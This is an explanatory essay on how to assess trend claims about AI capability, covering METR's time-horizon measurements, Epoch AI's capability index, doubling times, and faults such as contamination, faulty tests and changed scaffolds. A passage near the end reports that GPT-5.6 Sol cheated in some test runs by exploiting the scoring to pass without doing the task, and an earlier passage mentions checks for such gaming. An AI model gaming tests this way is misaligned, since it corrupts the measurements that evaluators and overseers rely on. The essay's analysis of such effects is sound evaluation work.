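# How to judge whether a trend shows sustained, cumulative improvement in AI capability

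## What a trend claim asserts and how the main trend lines are made

A *trend claim* is a statement that AI capability has changed in a regular way over time, based on dated measurements of successive AI systems. The best-known series of measurements comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of task that a system can finish, where length means the time a skilled person would need to do it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes another widely used series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single number for each system from the results of many different tests.

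These trend lines have considerable influence. The Indian Express described researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is tapering off or speeding up. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the same chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

Long trend lines are also hard to draw. Researchers mostly compare systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. New systems soon get nearly everything right, and the benchmark is then "saturated". Somebody writes a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts blog essay on METR's first results, points out that nobody has written a benchmark with questions easy enough to measure GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language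 model, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2025 model. METR and Epoch AI found different ways around this problem.

### Six claims in one sentence

In April 2026 The Indian Express reported that the length of task AI can do was doubling roughly every seven months over the long run and every three to four months more recently. It compared this with Moore's law, the observation about the density of components on computer chips. A person who says "the length of task that AI can do doubles every few months" may mean any of six things. Four of them make up the trend claim itself: direction, persistence, accumulation and visible improvement. The other two, acceleration and future continuation, are further claims that people tend to add without noticing.

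*Direction* is the least the sentence can mean: later systems do better than earlier ones on the same measure. Two systems from different dates, scored on the same test, are enough to support it if the gap between their scores is larger than the noise. Suppose a company's model scores 40% on a coding test for three releases in a row, then 60% for the next three, because the company bought training data that looks like the test. Later releases do better than earlier ones, but there was only one jump and no sustained rise, the retraining may have weakened some other skill, and people outside the company may not have noticed a difference.

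Most people who cite a trend also want *persistence*, a rise that continues over many systems and does not depend on one jump or one period. The evidence for persistence is a long run of releases, preferably from several developers, in which the rise remains when an analyst drops any one system or any one year. Persistence includes direction but can easily occur without the rest. If each of ten successive models were tuned harder on programming than the one before and became a little worse at translation, programming scores would rise at every step while the oldest model remained the best at translation.

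The missing property there is *accumulation*, which means that new systems keep earlier abilities and later gains build on earlier ones. To support a claim of accumulation, testers have to run new systems on old tasks and find some evidence that the new successes use the old skills as parts. Accumulation can occur in a single step and then stop. For example, a developer could release a successor that passes everything its predecessor passed and also finishes longer projects made up of those same tasks, then go bankrupt before anyone has used the model.

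The fourth element is *visible improvement*, a gain in work outside the tests, shown by evidence that outsiders can check. Records of real work that include the failures would support it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, is evidence of roughly this kind. The company estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks that need two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. These tasks are real work, but the estimates are OpenAI's own and are hard for outsiders to check.

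Visible improvement can also occur without later systems doing better than earlier ones. For example, a firm that keeps one model for two years can see its audited output rise as its staff learn which tasks to give it. More often, later systems score better on benchmarks without a matching improvement in practice. The Indian Express cites a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, while METR's own chart was rising. Software developers in the trial believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they were actually 19% slower. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 20%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and practice still exists and is growing, because horizons measured on benchmarks are rising much faster than those in OpenAI's and Google's internal work.

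*Acceleration* is a rise in the rate of improvement. To support a claim of acceleration, an analyst needs rates for two periods on the same scale, with errors small enough to tell the rates apart. For example, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Acceleration can be brief, since three releases in one spring may each gain more than the one before, after which improvement stops. A quantity that has doubled every seven months for six years has persistence but no acceleration.

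*Future continuation* is the claim that the line will keep rising. Past measurements alone cannot support this claim. A forecaster also needs reasons to think that whatever drove the rise (computing power, data, training methods) will keep driving it. The claim can be true even when the other claims about the trend are false. For example, a field might make no progress for a decade and then improve steeply after one invention, and a forecaster who predicted this during the flat years would have been right. The claim can also be false when the others are true, and on an ordinary benchmark it must eventually become false because no score can exceed 100%.

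METR's chart gives direct evidence about direction and persistence, and about acceleration once it has enough data points. It gives indirect evidence about accumulation, because the tasks range from very short to very long and a model that could no longer do the short ones would fit the pattern badly. It gives no evidence of visible improvement, since every task on it is a test task. Second Thoughts complains that many people read METR's original paper as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. That is a claim about continuation and about work outside the tests, and the measurements settle neither.

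### Capability, score and frontier

A score is a system's result on one test, while *capability* is what the system can do under stated conditions. A high score can overstate capability. As Second Thoughts points out, by 2018 language models had exceeded human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Equal scores on a single benchmark can also hide even major differences in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and two strong recent models would both get nearly everything right on an easy test.

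The "stated conditions" in that definition matter because they affect the score. To test a model on long tasks, METR wraps it in a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, describes how staff pick a scaffold by trial on a small set of tasks, limit the time and the amount of text the model may produce, and afterwards look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. The same model with a worse scaffold or a tighter limit would score lower. A capability figure therefore always measures a model together with its set-up, even when the chart names only the model.

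The *frontier* is the group of best-performing systems at a given date. Most trend lines run through frontier systems only, because averaging in small, cheap models would obscure how fast the best ones are improving. Ho and colleagues count a model as frontier if it set a new record when it came out, and a line through record-setters cannot fall. If the measurements are noisy, the line will creep upward even when all the systems are equally good, because one will eventually get a record score by chance. Whether the rise shows real improvement therefore depends on how large the steps are relative to the noise and how often they come. The trend also depends on which models were tested. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, since its staff cannot test everything.

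### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. For GPT-4 (March 2023) the figure was 4 minutes, for o1 (December 2024) 40 minutes, for GPT-5 (August 2025) 3 hours, and for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours.

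On an ordinary chart of those figures, 12 centimetres tall with 12 hours at the top, GPT-4 sits less than a millimetre above the floor and o1 about 7 millimetres up. The line looks almost flat before 2025 and then rises steeply. A *logarithmic scale* gives equal height to equal multiples instead of equal amounts, so the step from 1 minute to 2 takes as much room as the step from 6 hours to 12. On such a chart, the climbs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (a factor of 8) and from GPT-4 to o1 (a factor of 10) are nearly the same size.

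If a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, its growth is exponential, and on a logarithmic chart it makes a straight line. The slope of the line gives the *doubling time*, which is how long the quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. For two measurements h₁ and h₂ taken a time Δ apart:

doubling time = Δ × log 2 / log(h₂ / h₁)

The increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to GPT-5's 3 hours is a factor of 45, or about 5.5 doublings in 29 months, so each doubling took a little over 5 months. Two points make a poor estimate, and METR fits a line through many. Small differences in doubling time make a large difference when somebody extends the line. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the quantity by about 35, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 512.

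Many loose claims of acceleration come from charts with a linear scale. When task length doubles at a constant pace, each doubling adds more minutes than all the earlier doublings together, so the line gets steeper on a linear chart but is straight on a logarithmic one. Whether progress "is accelerating" therefore depends on the scale. For task length, acceleration usually means that the doubling time has become shorter.

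Two jumps of the same height on the chart are also not necessarily equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI systems varies with the time it takes a person. The relation is close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale for most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear on the chart as the same tenfold increase.

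### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task, which lets easy and hard tests share one axis. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an essay on METR's results, likens human time to a common currency for very different kinds of task.

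Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. The last seven are research-engineering problems of eight hours each. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, spent a total of 2,529 hours on timed attempts at most of the tasks.

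METR assigns each task the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. The geometric mean averages on a logarithmic scale, so one hour and four hours give two hours rather than two and a half. Where usable timings were missing, the researchers used estimates.

Kwa and colleagues then ran each model about eight times on each of the same tasks and scored every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a person achieves. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plainer account of the same study, reports that the models available then succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under 4 minutes, and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours.

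Somewhere in between lies the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, and to find it METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(b(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The sigmoid, or logistic, function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Large positive numbers give nearly 1, large negative numbers give nearly 0, and zero gives one half. Fitting the curve gives the values of h and b. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how sharply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer.

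Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks. The S-curve becomes a straight line when success rates are converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

- At 15 minutes the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. At 4 hours the odds are 1 to 4, which gives −1.39.
- Between 15 minutes and 4 hours the task length doubles four times, and the log-odds fall by 3.58, so they fall by about 0.90 per doubling.
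- A 50% chance means log-odds of zero. From 2.20 that takes 2.45 doublings, and 15 minutes doubled 2.45 times is about 82 minutes. That is the 50% horizon.
- An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or 1.39. That takes only 0.9 of a doubling from 15 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 28 minutes.

So one model has a horizon of 82 minutes or 28, depending on the reliability required. The ratio between the two depends only on the slope, and it is larger when success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Success falls more gradually for real models than for this toy one, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the slope stays about the same from model to model, the 80% line on a logarithmic chart is the 50% line moved down, with the same doubling time. Kwa and colleagues saw roughly this pattern.

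In the toy example, raising success on the 4-hour tasks from 20% to 30% increases the 50% horizon from 82 minutes to 111. Raising it to 80% gives a horizon of more than 450 hours, a figure that comes entirely from extending the curve far beyond any task in the test. As Lee explains, this is why METR needs hard tasks that a model fails as well as easy ones that it passes. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

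A real fit uses the whole suite, and METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon in terms of p(t), a model's average success rate on tasks from a given collection that take people a time t. If p(t) always falls as t grows, the horizon at success rate q is the t for which p(t) = q. The S-curve is only one way to estimate p(t). Because p(t) depends on the collection of tasks, a different collection would give a different horizon.

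METR then plots each model's h on a logarithmic scale against the date its developer announced it, and fits a straight line through the points. On the first data, the fitted h doubled about every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The estimation method doesn't force later models to do better or the points to fall along a line, so their roughly straight rise is a finding.

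METR (2026) has since revised the series by re-estimating the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged task suite. A further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported on METR's newer tests. This update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

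METR keeps a list of answers to common misreadings of the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. The model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks that it gets right. A long task is one that nobody can trivially split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair uncovers a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, so they are closer to new hires or freelancers than to people who know the project.

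Even near a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (the 3 hours above is a later estimate), it found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. For someone who wants to give a model such a task, knowing which third it falls in would be more useful than knowing the horizon.

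### How Epoch AI builds its index

METR's method needs a human time for every task, and most benchmarks come without one. Ho, Denain and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, published an approach in December 2025 that does without human times, and the ECI applies it to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. They model the score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is a slope that belongs to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A large a means that the questions are all about equally hard, so that scores shoot from near zero to near 100% within a narrow band of capability; a small a means a spread of easy and hard questions.

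This is the same S-curve as METR's, with C in place of log h and D in place of log t. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, whereas Epoch AI has no outside measurement of difficulty and infers it from the AI models' scores.

This would be circular with a single benchmark, but it isn't when some models have scores on more than one. A simple example has four invented models, an easy benchmark A and a hard benchmark B, with A's difficulty fixed at 0 and its slope at 1.

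| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not run | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| S | not run | 88% | 4 |

The scores on A, the easy test, directly give the capabilities of P, Q and R. Q's 88% corresponds to log-odds of about 2, and R's 95% to about 3, so those are their capabilities. Q and R also took B, the hard test, and their scores on it give its difficulty and slope. R scored 50% on B, so B's difficulty equals R's capability, which is 3. Q's capability is one unit lower, and its score of 12% corresponds to log-odds of about −2. Each unit of capability therefore raises the log-odds on B by 2, which is B's slope. S never took A, but its capability can now be calculated from its score on B. That score, 88%, corresponds to log-odds of about 2, so S is one unit above B's difficulty and has a capability of 4.

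The method puts P and S four units apart even though they have no test in common. Neither benchmark could have measured this gap alone, because S would have scored about 98% on A, and P about 0.25% on B. Without Q and R in the table, the scores would no longer link P to S, and S could have a capability of 4 or 40 with the same scores.

The real version does the same thing with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. It finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by choosing the values whose predicted scores come closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, so that the remaining models would have enough benchmarks in common. The fit is weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which hardly any model does well yet. Almost all the scores there sit on the flat bottom of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues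 think the fit somewhat overestimates those benchmarks' difficulties.

They acknowledge that summarizing a model in one number is a strong assumption. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The fit still accounted for about 80% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

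In the table, A's difficulty of 0 and slope of 1 were assumptions. Ho and colleagues had to make the same kind of choice because the scores don't determine the scale, and they used WinoGrande, a fairly easy benchmark of common-sense language puzzles. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are multiplied by ten and the slopes are divided by ten. The public ECI's numbers look quite different from the paper's only because it uses a different rescaling.

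In the paper's units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but calling GPT-5 "66% more capable" would be meaningless, because moving the scale's arbitrary zero point would change the percentage. Comparisons between gaps remain valid. The smaller model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 whatever the zero point and unit, and Ho and colleagues suggest the "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" as a yardstick for people who have used both. These comparisons still depend on the assumed S-curve, since a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the scale to anything outside them, but this also makes the index harder to interpret.

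One way to give the units some meaning is to convert capability scores (C) to METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures for models that had both and found a close relation (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). The time horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69C − 4.58). For GPT-4 this gives just under 4 minutes, which agrees with METR's figure. Each additional unit of capability corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long.

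Because C is in the exponent, a linear rise in capability produces exponential growth in the horizon. Ho and colleagues report that estimated capability has risen roughly linearly. People who cite them for "linear progress" may therefore be describing the same models over the same years as people who cite METR for "exponential progress".

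## Checking what is measured and whether the measure stayed the same

METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index both put systems from different years on one scale. A rise on that scale shows better systems only if the scale has measured the same thing throughout. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, wrote down what else can move a score. In slightly simplified notation:

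Y = h(θ; b, v, p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score and θ is the model's underlying ability, which is what a trend claim is about. The other letters stand for the benchmark (b) and its version (v), the prompts and scaffold (p), the computing budget the model may use while it works (r), and the judge or scoring procedure (j). The function h turns all of these into a number, and ε is noise. Costa doesn't estimate anything with the equation. It is bookkeeping: anyone who reads a rising Y as a rising θ assumes that everything else stayed fixed, or that somebody corrected for the changes. That gives four questions to ask of any trend line:

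- What is the measure meant to capture, and does it capture that?
- Did the tasks change along the way?
- Did the testing conditions change?
- Do several series that seem to agree share one source?

A measurement fault can make a trend's level wrong without changing its rate or direction. Suppose every human time in METR's data is twice as long as it should be. Every horizon is then doubled too, which moves all the points on the logarithmic chart up by the same distance and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Now suppose the times are right for short tasks but doubled for long ones. Newer models' horizons depend on the long tasks, so they are inflated while older models' are not, and the measured rate of improvement is too high. To reverse the trend's direction, a fault would have to be larger than the whole rise. In January 2026, METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's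 at 320 minutes, so the fault would have to favour the later model by a factor of about 90.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

*The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, calls METR's use of human time to measure difficulty arbitrary. The time people take to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on its length. Marcus and Davis think one could assemble a reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of either set right. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum essay, makes a similar objection. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard.

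In a January note, one of the original study's main authors conceded much of this (METR, 2026). Horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should rise with the hours of work. The METR author still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

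The level of a horizon is therefore seriously flawed, because it depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it. The growth rate is also flawed if a different collection would change some models' horizons by a larger factor than others'. If Marcus and Davis's two collections shifted every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would be the same on both. Readers who defended METR in the comments on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* compared the horizon with scaling laws, which describe the regular relation between a language model's size and its prediction error. Those laws aren't derived from first principles either, and they have predicted well. The essay acknowledges that an odd measure can turn out to be predictive, but sees little reason to expect that this one will.

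The choice of definition can change the measured rate of improvement. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, uses METR's data on people's attempts to define the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the gap probably arises because the alternative horizon is the point where two falling curves cross, one for the model's reliability and one for the people's. When the curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way.

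In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes how METR timed people on the tasks. The original study had about three successful timings per software task. METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers could earn more, although there were bonuses for speed. Participants were also new to each task. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. On problems from METR's own code, the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders.

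If the times were all too long by the same factor, the estimated level would be wrong but the doubling time wouldn't change. Witkin argues that the error probably grows with task length, because an expert can't do a ten-second task much faster than anyone else but might do a ten-hour task in two hours. The chart would then overstate the longest tasks the most, and the real doubling time would be longer than METR's estimate. METR replies that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

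METR's reply holds up for the long-run trend. If the shortest times are right, the longest are 5 times too long, and the error grows evenly between them on the logarithmic scale, then the true range is a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings instead of 13.3. A seven-month doubling time would become about 8.5 months. With an error of 18 times, the worst in METR's comparison, it would become about 10 months, and that comparison involved work where inside knowledge helps unusually much.

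Errors in task times affect the estimated doubling time more over a shorter period. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 32 months after GPT-4, and the rise from 3.5 to 320 minutes is 6.5 doublings. If the times at the upper end are 5 times too long and those around 3 minutes are right, only 4.2 of those doublings are real, and the doubling time goes from about 5 months to 7.6. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR author, has also warned that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

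### The shortage of long tasks

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks. Only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on 5 of those and relies on estimates for the other 26. No task takes longer than 30 hours.

In March 2026 METR worked out how noisy the task lengths are, using tasks for which it had several timings or both a timing and an earlier estimate. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. Because of this noise, the tasks that look longest are disproportionately the ones whose length METR overestimated, so a model that passes them gets too much credit.

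To estimate how much noise in the task lengths affected the horizons, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction was small for models before Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, about two-thirds of a doubling, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. An error that inflates mainly the newest models' horizons makes the growth rate look too high in the most recent part of the trend, where people look for acceleration.

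METR's published error margins leave this out, as Witkin pointed out, because METR calculates them by redrawing the tasks at random and refitting the curve with the human times held fixed. Even so, the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and writes that the nearly saturated task suite makes it very hard to tell strong models apart.

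In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus objected that METR's task suite is too easy only for measuring horizons at 50% success, and that it still has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. It does, but METR can't easily use that room, because the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% figure. For a 99% horizon, METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

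With so few long tasks, the results also depend on how METR fits the curve. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program penalized steep slopes (a form of regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its 50% point is extrapolated from tasks it mostly passes, and a shallower curve puts that point too high. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is 5.4 hours if its log-odds of success fall by 0.9 with each doubling of task length, and 6.7 hours if they fall by 0.8. For a weak model, most of the data come from tasks it fails, and a shallower curve puts the 50% point too low.

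The penalty therefore raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The penalty had distorted the estimated growth rate, but only slightly, since a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling.

Other modelling choices matter more. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's formula can fit those failures only by flattening the curve of success rate against task length. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting success rates to task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5. Across recent models, the alternatives mostly gave lower 50% horizons than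 the official method, though most models' estimates changed less than Claude Opus 4.6's. An analyst who wants the rate of improvement over the last few months should check whether other curves give a similar rate.

### Linking one version to the next

In January 2026, METR updated its task suite from version 1.0 to 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR had mostly retested the same models on different tasks. METR attributed the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, treated it as the most relevant news in the update because the estimates of AI progress had become much faster.

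Comparing results across versions requires *linking*, which places scores from both on one scale by means of systems or tasks common to both. In the earlier example of Epoch AI's method, models Q and R did this for benchmarks A and B. For two versions of a time horizon, an analyst takes the models with both values and fits a line:

log(new horizon) = α + β log(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which changes the level but not the doubling time. If β is larger than 1, the new version stretches every gap on the logarithmic chart by a factor of β. A model that was one doubling ahead of another is now β doublings ahead, and the doubling time shrinks to the old one divided by β.

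Costa fitted this line to seven systems and found β = 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure of 131, so the change of tasks is enough to explain most of the apparent speed-up.

Seven systems are very few, however. Costa calculates that an analyst would need about 31 common systems to detect a 10% stretch reliably. Leaving out one system at a time moved his β between 1.126 and 1.275. METR's announcement lists seven models with both values, in minutes:

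| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The same fit to these pairs gives a β of about 1.26, so Costa's inputs must have differed a little. Without the two GPT-4 versions, β falls to about 1.03, which is almost a pure shift. Nearly all the stretch therefore comes from GPT-4's poorer results on the new suite, not from wider gaps among the 2025 models. Dropping one system at a time can't reveal this, because at least one GPT-4 version always stays in. A trend line that starts at GPT-4 has to allow for the revision, which barely affects the rate measured among the five 2025 models alone.

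METR did not rerun any model from before 2023, so its long-run doubling time of seven months combines old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for all later models, without linking the two series. This probably does little harm, because those three models' horizons are all under a minute and depend on tasks that take people seconds, whereas the 73 added tasks all came from the set of longer software tasks.

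The result of a link can also depend on the scale used. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores converted to log-odds, β was 0.976, about what one would expect if MMLU-Pro were a uniformly harder version of MMLU. With the same scores expressed as raw percentages, β was 1.312, and with their logarithms it was 1.984. Anyone who joins the November 2026 results of Kinniment and colleagues to the version 1.1 line needs to establish a new link, because METR had changed its tasks again.

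### Faulty and leaked tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%, unless its solutions happened to match what the faulty tests require. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which is called *contamination*.

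Faulty tests have little effect on a weak model's score, because it would have failed those problems anyway, but they lower a strong model's score. This flattens the trend near the top and makes improvement look slower than it is. Contamination can make improvement look faster, because newer models train on newer text, which is more likely to include the problems and their published solutions. Since both faults affect SWE-bench Verified, its latest scores are poor evidence of the rate of improvement. A rise from low to middling scores is still reasonable evidence that models have improved, provided that contamination can't account for most of it.

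In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A jump in scores between the two versions could come from better models or better answer keys. To tell which, evaluators can run an old model on the new version.

Estimates of contamination in METR's tasks vary. Witkin matched 35 families of software tasks in the original suite to METR's own risk ratings. Eleven families consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were themselves public. METR counts individual tasks in the enlarged suite and finds public statements and solutions for about 15% of them.

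METR checked how much contamination mattered by recalculating every horizon without the public tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, so contamination can't explain much of the long rise. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks. One of them involves training a small chatbot, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at it every time, though Claude Opus 4.5 never had.

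Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 is good at this type of optimisation problem and that a few such tasks carry too much weight. Whether the cause is memorisation or overweighted tasks, the error affects the latest point on the trend line and therefore the recent rate.

### Changes in the testing conditions

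METR changed its testing software and its task suite at about the same time. It tested five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The differences were very small when METR repeated the comparison with three models on the new tasks. The software change mostly added scatter around the trend line without changing its slope.

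A set-up designed for one model can greatly raise that model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve. In September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. With the foundation's standard software, which favours no company, the model scored 62.7%. With software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context during a long session, it scored 99.9%.

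The higher score may better reflect what customers can get from the model. But a chart that tested earlier models with the standard software and GPT-6 Astra with the specially adapted set-up would include 37 points of progress that came from the set-up. Either score supports the same conclusion about the direction of the trend. An analyst who wants to measure the rate needs to use the standard score throughout or a specially adapted set-up for every model.

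Scoring rules had an even larger effect on METR's 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. In some runs the model cheated by exploiting the test to get a passing score instead of doing the task. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

The highest of these figures is about 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Both 71 and 270 hours are also far longer than the longest task in the suite. On the lowest count, GPT-5.6 Sol falls slightly short of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, so we can't even tell from these two models whether the figure rose or fell between them. The long rise since GPT-4 is far too large for this dispute to cast doubt on it.

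### Several series with one source

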